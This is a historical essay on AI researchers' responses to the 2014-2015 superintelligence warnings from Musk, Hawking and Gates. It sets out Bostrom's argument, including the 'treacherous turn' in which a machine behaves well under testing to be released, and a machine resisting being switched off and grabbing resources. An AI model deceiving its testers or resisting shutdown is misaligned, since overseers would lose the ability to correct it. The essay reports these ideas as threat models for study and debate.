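# How machine learning researchers received the superintelligence warnings of Musk, Hawking and Gates, 2014 to 2015

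## Bostrom's argument and the state of machine learning in 2014

In 2014 and 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, and Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, publicly warned that machines smarter than people could endanger humanity. None of the three worked in artificial intelligence (AI) research. Researchers who built AI systems replied in interviews, essays and an open letter. Some were sympathetic, but many were irritated and complained that the warnings exaggerated what the technology could do.

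Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was behind much of the alarm. Oxford University Press published it in Britain in July and in the United States in September. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford University, directed the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale threats to humanity. By superintelligence he meant a machine intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly every domain, and he presented it as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Press coverage often merged his argument with the remarks of Musk, Hawking and Gates, and researchers often answered the merged version. Bostrom's argument is more conditional than either that version or the three men's remarks.

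### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom does not present his case as a formal proof. In the month the book appeared, the legal philosopher John Danaher rebuilt its central chapter as numbered premises on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014). The steps below largely follow his version, but begin with the claim about machine ability and end with the practical conclusion.

1. Machines may come to exceed people in general intelligence, and human level is not a natural stopping place.
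2. More or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Very different final goals give a capable agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
4. A machine able to improve its own design might become far more capable in a short time, an event known as an intelligence explosion. The first project to get there could then outrun every rival and be in a position to shape the future alone.
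5. Human bodies consist of usable matter, and human life depends on many more resources nearby. A first superintelligence could therefore have both the power and the reason to do things that lead to human extinction.
6. People therefore have to work out how to control such a machine before anyone builds it, since afterwards they may be unable to correct a mistake.

The second step depends on a narrow definition of intelligence. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), in which Bostrom had already worked out both theses, defines it roughly as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A mind can have any amount of that skill and use it to count the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis concerns what is logically possible, and Bostrom notes in a footnote that it leaves open how hard it would be to give a real machine any particular goal. He uses it to argue that a sufficiently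 clever machine can't be assumed to be wise or kind as well.

The danger in Bostrom's argument comes from instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate aims would help an agent achieve almost any goal. He lists five: preserving itself, keeping its present goals intact, becoming smarter, improving its technology, and acquiring more resources. He adds that grabbing resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has powerful competitors or no easy way to expand, and that knowing an agent's intermediate aims is not enough to predict its actions.

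His best-known illustration is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in existence. The machine would have a reason to get rid of people, because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because their bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips. In the interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), Bostrom added that most possible final goals seem to have similar implications if the agent is capable enough to achieve them fully. A modest target does not obviously help, because a machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to keep checking that it had made 32.

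The machine in Bostrom's argument does not hate anyone, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom allows for a system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. Chen (2014) reported in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* that he devised the paperclip example to expose the habit of imagining such machines as very clever people. The machine would not need a robot body either, since it might persuade or manipulate people into acting for it. Bostrom (2015) complained in *A Difficult Topic* that discussions of the subject still kept returning to films and novels.

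Bostrom gave no near date for superintelligence. Asked how long humanity had, he answered, "Nobody knows." In the expert surveys he cites in his book, the median estimate for a 50% chance of human-level machines was 2040, and he thought the experts had put too little probability on much later dates. He argued for starting early on the control problem because it was difficult and might take decades to solve. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage (2015) observed that newspaper rebuttals often missed this argument and pointed to the limits of existing systems as if those limits settled the matter.

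The fourth step is the most exposed. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so that a machine better than people at all such activities could design still better machines. Bostrom turns this into a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. While human engineers supply the effort, optimization power grows slowly. Past what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system supplies most of the effort itself, so optimization power grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and progress is steady. The rate of growth therefore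 depends on how recalcitrance changes, which nobody had measured.

Brundage admired the book but thought it had hardly settled the question, and he set out three objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a collection of many separate skills, with no single way to improve them all, so one project was unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that technologies progress faster when more is spent on them, with spending as a rough measure of effort. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher at the Université de Montréal, suggested that exponentially growing complexity might one day block progress in AI, and that human intelligence may face the same limit. Computers could then stop at about human intelligence, though with quick access to much more knowledge. Any of these objections, if correct, would weaken the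 case that one machine could take over, but they don't bear on the orthogonality thesis. Even a slower or more limited rise would leave people with capable machines whose goals they had to get right.

Bostrom argued that testing a system before release, an engineer's natural precaution, could fail to reveal that it is dangerous. In the scenario he called the "treacherous turn", an agent with harmful goals and enough understanding of its situation would behave well during the tests because good behavior would get it released. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book, describes a second version that requires no initial deceit. A machine whose goal is to make its sponsor happy gives useful answers and earns money, and it grows more pleasing as it improves, until it becomes able to implant electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain. Until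 then, every observation would have supported the rule that smarter systems are safer.

Danaher saw a problem with this reply. If safe and unsafe machines would both behave well under test, then it seems that no amount of testing could rule out the danger, and one could even suspect that a dangerous machine already exists and is hiding its abilities. He thought that Bostrom might accept a milder version, in which a long record of harmless behavior does lower the probability of danger, but he did not find that qualification in the chapter. The argument was an awkward one to put to machine learning researchers, who trusted what they could build and measure, because it implied that reassuring measurements might mean little.

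### Machine learning as its practitioners saw it

In machine learning (ML), a branch of AI, a program learns its behavior from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. One ML method, the neural network, passes data through layers of simple connected units and adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs are right. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers.

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto entered a deep network in ImageNet, a yearly contest in labeling photographs. The network's five best guesses missed the right label for about 15 percent of the pictures, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up. Similar networks were also improving speech recognition, and in 2013 the London company DeepMind showed a network that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen.

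Large companies were quick to buy machine learning start-ups and hire researchers. Google bought Hinton's start-up in March 2013 and DeepMind in January 2014. Facebook hired Yann LeCun in December 2013 to run a new AI laboratory, and the Chinese search company Baidu made Andrew Ng its chief scientist in May 2014. These men and a handful of colleagues, who did not all work in the same part of AI, answered many of the questions reporters asked about Musk and Hawking.

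| Researcher | Position around 2014 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | University of Toronto and Google | ML: neural networks |
| Yann LeCun | New York University and Facebook | ML: neural networks, especially for images |
| Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal | ML: neural networks |
| Andrew Ng | Stanford University and Baidu | ML |
| Thomas Dietterich | Oregon State University | ML |
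| Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley; co-author of the standard AI textbook | Wider AI: reasoning and decision-making, with some work on learning |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft Research | Wider AI: decisions under uncertainty |
| Oren Etzioni | Head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Seattle | Wider AI: language and knowledge from text |
| Rodney Brooks | Founder of Rethink Robotics; formerly of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Wider AI: robotics |

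*Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about 2014 by the AI researcher Bart Selman of Cornell University, described the change. Selman thought the main development was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed methods for planning and reasoning on the assumption that other systems would supply the machine's sight and hearing, and such systems now existed. He noted that the core ideas of neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Many researchers had given up on them in the meantime, and the field had not foreseen the advance. He also described commercial interest on a scale new to AI.

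The same slides list the deeper meaning of language and common sense as still missing, and nobody knew whether the new methods would reach them. Selman illustrated the problem with an example from Etzioni, in which a large ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of Styrofoam. A child knows that "it" is the table, but a program that has only the grammar cannot determine this, because the answer depends on knowing what Styrofoam is like.

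Bostrom described the technology similarly in *Superintelligence*. He wrote that essentially every system in use was narrow; a chess program, for example, could only play chess. Analyzing a visual scene or controlling a robot in a natural environment remained hard. The best programs for the board game Go played like very strong amateurs as of 2012, and he guessed that they might beat the world champion in about a decade. His guess proved too cautious, though many researchers considered him an alarmist: DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals, in March 2016.

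Older researchers had another reason to distrust large claims. The field had twice gone through an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest fell after promises were not met. Bostrom recounts this history. The first programs, in the 1950s and 1960s, solved small problems by trying out combinations, but the number of combinations grows exponentially as problems get larger. In a logic with five axioms and one rule of inference, a search for a five-line proof has 5⁵, or 3,125, possibilities to check, while a search for a fifty-line proof has 5⁵⁰, about 9 × 10³⁴, which no computer could get through. By the mid-1970s, many projects were clearly never going to deliver, and funding and interest declined.

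The second boom came in the early 1980s, when Japan launched a large state-backed computing project and other countries followed. Companies built hundreds of "expert systems", programs that drew conclusions from rules that specialists supplied. The small ones were of little use and the large ones cost too much to maintain. By the end of the decade private investors were avoiding anything labelled "artificial intelligence", and academics had begun to avoid the label too.

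The two AI winters left researchers cautious. Bostrom quotes Nils Nilsson, a veteran of the field's early decades, who heard younger colleagues say "let us not risk losing our respectability" and thought that this worry made them timid. The same caution led researchers to fear a hype backlash, in which exaggerated claims about AI, hopeful or frightening, bring a loss of trust, funding or freedom to do research. Both winters, though, had followed promises of success. It was reasonable to guess that frightening predictions would do the same kind of damage, but there was no precedent within AI to support it.

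### How the field had treated the question before

According to Bostrom, the founders of AI expected human-level machines soon but mostly gave no thought to machines beyond that level, or to whether their work carried risks. The profession's first organized response came in 2008, when Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, commissioned a panel on long-term AI futures and co-chaired it with Selman. AAAI lists twenty-five panel members, including Dietterich, Etzioni and Ng. One of the panel's tasks was to respond to concerns that humans could lose control of intelligent machines. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975.

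The chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), published an interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The group proposed telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also saw value in research on verifying how complex systems behave, to minimize surprises, and some members wanted a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion" before anyone judged its likelihood. The chairs' summary includes no vote or count of opinions, so it is hard to tell how deep the skepticism was.

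Selman later recalled in his slides that the warnings of that period came from outside AI and struck the panel as too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". The complaint that outsiders were exaggerating thus predated the warnings of Musk, Hawking and Gates by five years.

Some AI researchers were interested in the subject before Musk, Hawking and Gates gave their warnings. In August 2013 Russell chaired a discussion of what would happen if AI succeeded, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Beijing. It was held on a Friday afternoon, with no contributed talks after it, and the speakers wondered whether anyone would come. Bryson (2013), one of the speakers, reported in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* that the hall was full, with a larger audience than many of the conference's main lectures had. Russell endorsed Bostrom's book when it appeared. In a comment printed by the Future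 of Humanity Institute, he said it made "a persuasive case" that the future impact of AI was perhaps the most important issue humanity had ever faced. Horvitz followed the AAAI panel with a longer-lived study, whose roots he traced to the panel in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

By about 2014 Selman saw a change of sentiment in "a good fraction" of AI researchers, who now thought progress was speeding up dramatically. This was one man's impression, and he had been thinking about the subject for years, but he attributed the change to developments in the laboratory, above all machine perception that had begun to work. He found no agreement on how to respond. The biologists of 1975 had faced immediate hazards that physical containment could reduce, whereas the techniques behind a lethal drone are also used in driverless cars. He thought building safeguards into the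 systems themselves was more promising, either as provable limits on their behavior or as separate programs that would monitor them as they ran.

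## What Musk, Hawking and Gates said

The first of the public warnings came from Hawking and three co-authors. On May 1, 2014, about two months before Bostrom's book appeared in Britain, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) published a short article in the London newspaper The Independent. Russell was the only AI researcher among the four. The other two co-authors, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, were physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They tied the article to *Transcendence*, a new film in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind lives on in a computer. The Independent put only Hawking's name in the headline, and people soon took the article to be his alone.

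The four wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history but might also be "the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They discussed autonomous weapons, then economic upheaval, and finally machines that surpass people. They argued that no physical law stops matter from computing better than a human brain does. Citing I. J. Good, they added that a superhuman machine could keep improving its own design, and they called such an "explosive transition" possible without saying how likely it was. They wrote that the effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem.

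The article makes about half of Bostrom's argument, that machines can pass the human level, that an intelligence explosion might follow, and that people should work on control beforehand. It does not explain why a machine would do harm, and it leaves out the two steps about a machine's goals, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence.

### Musk's nukes and demons

Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter on August 3, 2014. He called it "worth reading" and wrote, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reproduced a second post from the same day, in which Musk hoped that humanity was not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but thought this "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands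 over to the main software. The book was not due out in the United States until September 1, according to East Idaho News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014), so many Americans saw the comparison with nuclear weapons before they could read Bostrom's argument.

Musk's first post repeated Bostrom's call for caution but left out the argument for it. Its comparison of AI to nuclear weapons also suggested that the danger lay in somebody deciding to use it, whereas Bostrom's machine could do harm without a hostile owner. Musk made a better comparison in March 2015, when he and Gates talked with Robin Li, the head of Baidu. He compared AI with nuclear research in general: "Releasing the energy is easy; containing that energy safely is very difficult." He wanted vastly more effort to go into safety than into advancing AI, according to *Bill Gates and Elon Musk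 on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. This comparison is close to Bostrom's control problem because the danger is losing control, as in a reactor meltdown, rather than someone choosing to use a bomb.

Musk made the most quoted of these remarks on October 24, 2014, at an MIT symposium for the centenary of its aeronautics and astronautics department. Someone in the audience asked whether he planned to enter AI and whether the technology was anywhere near ready. Musk replied that, if he had to guess, AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", and that he was increasingly inclined to want some national or international regulatory oversight. He added, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," and described stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the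 demon, but it doesn't work out. The transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* ends with a question about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Musk said HAL would be "like a puppy dog" by comparison.

Musk's image of the demon only partly matches Bostrom's argument. The magician wrongly believes he can control the demon, and Bostrom also warned that people might believe they had a machine under control when they did not. But Bostrom's machine, unlike a demon, is not wicked. Musk added the call for regulation, which is not one of the steps in Bostrom's argument.

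### Hawking's second warning

On December 2, 2014, the BBC broadcast an interview with Hawking, who had motor neurone disease and was using a new Intel system to speak. The system used machine learning software from the British company SwiftKey to learn his habits and suggest the words he might want next. A question about this equipment prompted his best-known sentence about AI, quoted at the start of the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race."

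Hawking granted that the primitive forms of AI built so far had been very useful, but said full AI would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate". People, held back by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". In May he and his co-authors had called an intelligence explosion possible, but now he said it would happen once people built full AI. He did not mention recalcitrance, on which the speed of the explosion depends in Bostrom's account.

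Hawking also gave a different reason for the danger than Bostrom did. In his version, people lose an evolutionary race to a faster rival. Bostrom's machine takes the resources that people need, whether or not it is competing with anyone. The BBC's report includes nothing from Hawking about learning to avoid the risks, which was the purpose of the May article.

### Gates on Reddit, Musk at Nvidia

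Gates was the last of the three to comment, and he said the least. On January 28, 2015, he answered questions from the public on Reddit. A user called beastcoin asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet traffic could protect people from it. Gates did not address encryption. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," he wrote. He expected that machines would at first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, he wrote, the intelligence would be "strong enough to be a concern". He agreed with Musk "and some others", and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* includes his full reply.

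beastcoin used the phrase "existential threat", and Gates did not repeat it. Gates gave a rough order of events but no mechanism, and he named Musk but not Bostrom. He was not gloomy about the technology. Design News (2015) reported that in the same session he predicted that within ten years computers would be very good at vision, speech and translation, and robots would be able to pick fruit and move hospital patients.

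In March 2015 Musk appeared in San Jose at a conference held by Nvidia, whose chips researchers use to train neural networks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jen-Hsun Huang, reminded him on stage of his earlier remarks about nuclear weapons and the demon, and asked how he reconciled them with the promise of deep learning. HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Talks Titan X, Next-Gen Pascal, Deep Learning And Elon Musk* (2015) says that Musk "sort of dodged the question", but the transcript in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Describes the Future of Self-Driving Cars* shows him answering it later in the conversation. He said he was not worried about "something narrow like autonomous cars" and added, "It's the deep intelligence stuff where we need to be cautious."

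Bostrom also distinguishes between narrow and general systems, and Musk did not retract his warnings by doing the same. The distinction also suited him as head of Tesla. He told the same audience that he almost viewed self-driving as "a solved problem" and expected to be there in a few years. A listener who disliked exaggeration could have objected to that forecast as easily as to his talk of a demon.

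| Statement | What it kept of Bostrom's argument | Where the danger comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, May 2014 | Machines can surpass people; an intelligence explosion is possible; control needs work in advance | Loss of control, with no account of the machine's goals |
| Musk on Twitter, August 2014 | The need for great care | Power on the scale of nuclear weapons |
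| Musk at MIT, October 2014 | False confidence about control | Something like an evil spirit |
| Hawking to the BBC, December 2014 | Machines can surpass people; an intelligence explosion, now expected | Competition with a faster-evolving rival |
| Gates on Reddit, January 2015 | Machines will become far more capable | The strength of the intelligence |
| Musk at Nvidia's conference, March 2015 | Narrow systems differ from general ones | Not stated |

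None of the six statements includes the orthogonality thesis or instrumental convergence, which Bostrom uses to explain why a machine that nobody meant to be hostile would harm people. A listener who hears only that the machine will be powerful and dangerous has to imagine a motive for it, and the obvious ones come from films.

Lack of space can't fully account for the omission. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studied the control problem, explained the missing steps in a few sentences of the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He wrote that the machine would not "wake up" and turn malicious, but would kill people as a side effect of using all available resources to pursue its goals. He quoted Russell, who co-wrote the May article, on both points, so at least Russell could have supplied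 them there.

### Musk's stakes in DeepMind and Vicarious

Musk invested in AI before he became known for fearing it. In 2012 he met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and showed him around his rocket factory. Musk said that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid ended civilization on Earth. Hassabis told him to add superintelligent machines to his list of threats, according to *THE CONTROL KEY*, a Time magazine article carried by Magzter. In Gizmodo Australia's version, taken from the New York Times, Hassabis was looking for investors and pointed out that the machines could follow people to Mars. Musk had not thought of this, and soon afterwards he put money into DeepMind. Both anecdotes were told years later, but in each of them Hassabis, who was building AI himself, raised the danger with Musk two years before Bostrom's book came out.

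Musk told CNBC on June 17, 2014, that he had invested in DeepMind and Vicarious, a San Francisco start-up, to "keep an eye on what's going on" rather than for the return (Weiss, 2014). He brought up *Terminator* himself, and Fortune (2017) quotes him as adding that "there are some scary outcomes". His point was that the film's characters had not expected the disaster, and he borrowed the Monty Python line that nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition. This resembles Bostrom's concern, since both men feared an unintended result, but *Terminator* is also about murderous robots.

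Musk, the Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher invested $40 million in Vicarious, according to Live Science (2014). The company wanted to reach human-level vision, language and movement with a single set of methods. Investing in such companies is an odd precaution, because an investor may learn what a company is doing but also helps pay for the technology he fears.

Musk also wrote that the leading AI companies recognized the danger and had "taken great steps to ensure safety". They believed they could keep bad superintelligences from "escaping into the Internet", though he was not sure they were right. A Popular Science journalist interviewing researchers early in 2015 asked Vicarious what time and resources it put into such safeguards. After co-founder D. Scott Phoenix replied, the journalist concluded in *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better*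 (2015) that superintelligence was "simply not on their radar". The other founder, Dileep George, said in the magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* that the field was a long way from building anything that could concern the general public.

Musk had presented Vicarious as his view into AI, but the company neither shared his worry nor took the precautions he described. Its answer weakened his claim to inside knowledge, although he may have had DeepMind in mind, which the question to Vicarious did not cover. The answer did little to weaken Bostrom's argument, which did not depend on what a start-up was doing in 2014. If anything, Vicarious was an example of what Bostrom was complaining about, since it aimed at human-level AI and had no plans for controlling it.

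### Were they echoing Bostrom?

Hawking's article came out before Bostrom's book, although news reports often treated all three men as Bostrom's followers. Hawking and his co-authors cited Good and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and listed Bostrom's institute among the four doing serious work, but did not name Bostrom. They were familiar with his ideas, however. Bostrom had published both of his theses about machine goals by 2012, and Moss (2014), announcing the article on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty, noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to CSER, Musk joined the same board a few months before his MIT talk. Hawking and Musk belonged to a small circle that had been discussing the subject for some time, and Bostrom's book set out the circle's ideas most fully.

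Musk read and promoted Bostrom's book, so "echo" fits his August post reasonably well. But his interest was older, and Bostrom was not his only source. He also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a book on the dangers of AI, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*.

Gates praised Bostrom's book after his own warning, and his Reddit answer doesn't show whether he had read it by January 2015. In the March 2015 conversation with Li, he said that he would "highly recommend" it. *Gates & Musk discuss AI* (Tegmark, 2015) records that he asked of those who dismissed the concern, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" He recommended the book again in June 2016, along with *The Master Algorithm*, an introduction to machine learning by the ML researcher Pedro Domingos, according to Quartz's *Bill Gates says these are the two books we should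 all read*. His concern has grown since. In August 2026 he said that addressing the risks of AI should be "the world's top priority", and that the industry was knowingly playing them down because of the money at stake, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute also used the famous names. It put Gates's recommendation at the top of its page about the book, followed by Musk's post with the sentence about nuclear weapons removed.

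Researchers who answered Hawking or Musk in these months were therefore not necessarily answering Bostrom, and those who answered Hawking's May article were also answering their colleague Russell, though few readers would have known this from the headlines.

### How the press presented the warnings

Editors tended to make the remarks sound more certain and to add robots. Musk had offered a guess, qualified with "probably", but Live Science's headline stated that AI "Is Humanity's 'Biggest Existential Threat'". Gates had said he was "concerned", which The Week turned into "Artificial Intelligence is a threat to humans". In Australia, The New Daily's *Gates warns of robot rise* (2015) said he feared "super robots", although his answer, printed below, mentioned only machines and intelligence. International Business Times described Bostrom's book as one that "involves a robot uprising", though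 his argument doesn't depend on robots or an uprising.

The pictures were cruder still. eTeknix illustrated the MIT remark with *Terminator 2*, and Silicon UK ran Gates's mild paragraph beside a drawing of a robot chase captioned "Crush, kill, destroy". The news agency AFP (2014), whose reports go to newspapers around the world, made its own comparison between Hawking's scenario and the *Terminator* films. Journalists had some excuse, since Musk had mentioned *Terminator* before most of them did and Hawking's article opened by mentioning a Hollywood film.

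Examples like these prove little about coverage as a whole. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) measured how the New York Times covered AI between January 1986 and mid-2016. Ethan Fast of Stanford and Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who had commissioned the AAAI panel, gathered more than three million articles and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, judged whether it was about AI, and rated its attitude to the future of AI from pessimistic to optimistic. They also marked which hopes and fears from a list appeared in it, including the fear of losing control of AI.

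Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the whole period. Both kinds became more common after 2009 as the newspaper wrote more about AI. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control more than tripled from its 1980s level. Fast and Horvitz then trained a program on the labeled paragraphs, ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, and found a similar rise.

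The tripling is based on small numbers, with only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz also counted a fear as present if a single worker had marked it, and when they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. They analyzed only text, and the New York Times is hardly typical of the websites that ran pictures of the Terminator. The study also cannot show how much of the fear came from Musk, Hawking and Gates, because AI coverage began to rise steeply in late 2009, well before any of them spoke up. It is evidence against the idea that the press had turned on AI, since coverage in the New York Times was still more optimistic than pessimistic, though a growing share of its articles raised the fear of losing control of AI that the three men had made famous.

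## The first replies from AI researchers, late 2014 and January 2015

In the three months after Musk's remark about the demon on October 24, 2014, several well-known AI researchers responded in essays. Most argued that thinking machines were too far off to worry about, or that a clever machine would have no reason to turn on people. A few asked what an intelligence explosion would require.

### Brooks and the long wait for machines with intentions

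Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, was among the first to reply. He wrote *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that November for the Rethink Robotics website, and Robohub reprinted it. He was answering "high profile people who are in tech but not AI", and he told them to relax. He thought they had mistaken a real advance in one part of AI for progress toward a machine with a will of its own. Deep learning let a program tell whether a picture showed a cat, without teaching it what a cat is or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, and without giving it any desires.

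Brooks thought the Roomba had perhaps more intention than any other robot. It finds its way around furniture that someone has moved, and it circles over a patch of floor until its sensor stops detecting dirt. But it treats a person like any other obstacle, and it does not know that houses exist. Brooks argued that an evil machine would have to intend harm and understand people well enough to outwit them, and he expected those abilities to take centuries to develop. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, there would be AI "with the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years.

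He did not think faster computers alone would shorten the wait. People had flown winged aircraft for more than a century before anyone got one to land on a branch, as birds do all the time. Researchers managed it mainly by working out the mathematics of stalling, with some help from computing power.

Brooks also cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts made similar predictions, and both tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that nobody knew when it would arrive. Sotala answered in a comment, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reproduced in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. He found it curious that Brooks said everyone was guessing and then, in the next paragraph, declared human-level AI too distant to worry about, since if nobody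 knows when it will arrive, it could be soon or late.

In its reply, published in January 2015, MIRI compared AI with flight as it looked in 1850. A well-informed person then had good reason to doubt that anyone would fly within sixty years, but no good reason to be sure that flight was centuries away. In an essay for Edge, an online magazine, Russell pointed out that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than a day after Ernest Rutherford confidently dismissed atomic energy. That case is dramatic, and Brooks's example, the slow development of aircraft that can perch, points the other way. Together, Russell's and Brooks's examples support wide uncertainty, which was Bostrom's position rather than Brooks's.

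Brooks and Bostrom hardly differed on the state of the technology. Bostrom wrote in January 2015 that machines were "currently very bad at thinking" outside narrow domains. He did not expect a breakthrough soon, because he thought the experts' forecasts gave too little weight to late dates. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, agreed with him in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). In answering Brooks, MIRI argued for starting early on the grounds that it would be little comfort to learn that human-level AI was 200 years away if a safe version was 250 years away.

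Brooks's November essay therefore argues against the belief that evil machines are coming soon, which readers of the headlines might well have held but Bostrom did not. To answer Bostrom, Brooks would have had to show that preparation could safely wait, a claim that Andrew Ng made more directly a few months later.

Brooks returned to the subject in January with a better argument in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015). He wrote that when people see a machine do one thing well, they wrongly assume it can do everything a person who did that thing could do. A new program could label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, but unlike a person, it did not know where the baby was in the picture or how the baby's parts fit together. Brooks expected that a collage of scattered baby parts would fool it into answering "baby". He compared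 the fear of runaway AI to seeing a more efficient car engine and concluding that warp drives would arrive soon.

Brooks's warning was fair, and it applied to hopeful forecasts as much as to frightening ones. It affected the first step of Bostrom's argument, that machines may come to exceed people in general intelligence, only by making that step look remote. His evidence was also mixed, since he granted that image labeling had gone much better than AI practitioners would have predicted five years earlier.

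Brooks observed that a chess program does not know it is outsmarting anyone, or even that it is playing chess, but its lack of understanding does not help its opponent. MIRI made this point about Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It argued that anyone whose life depended on the game would care how good the machine was at winning, not whether it met a definition of "chess player".

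### Etzioni's calculator

Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, answered Musk and Hawking in December 2014, about a week after Hawking's BBC interview. The University of Washington's computer science department quoted the main passages of his essay in *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*. Etzioni wrote that the popular fear of AI was wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". He compared expecting AI to start doing what it wants to expecting that "a calculator will start making its own calculations". He added that programs at the time could not pass a fourth-grade science test. Software has long since overcome that limit. He also argued that unjustified fear could deprive humanity of life-saving advances.

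Written out in steps, his argument is roughly this:

1. A machine would set out to destroy people only if it had purposes of its own.
2. Intelligence is the ability to carry out a task well. It does not supply purposes, just as faster arithmetic does not give a calculator a reason to calculate.
3. AI researchers are making machines more intelligent.
4. Their success will therefore not, by itself, produce machines that set out to destroy people.

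Bostrom accepts the second step, which is close to his own orthogonality thesis. He could even accept the conclusion, because the machine he describes destroys people only as a side effect of doing something else. Etzioni's argument is sound against a machine that rebels, as machines do in films, but it leaves out the harm a machine could do while carrying out an assigned task.

The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar argument on Edge in November. He wrote that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection. Muehlhauser was glad to see Pinker agree with the orthogonality thesis, but answered that, because of instrumental convergence, a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would endanger people for the same reasons as Bostrom's paperclip maximizer.

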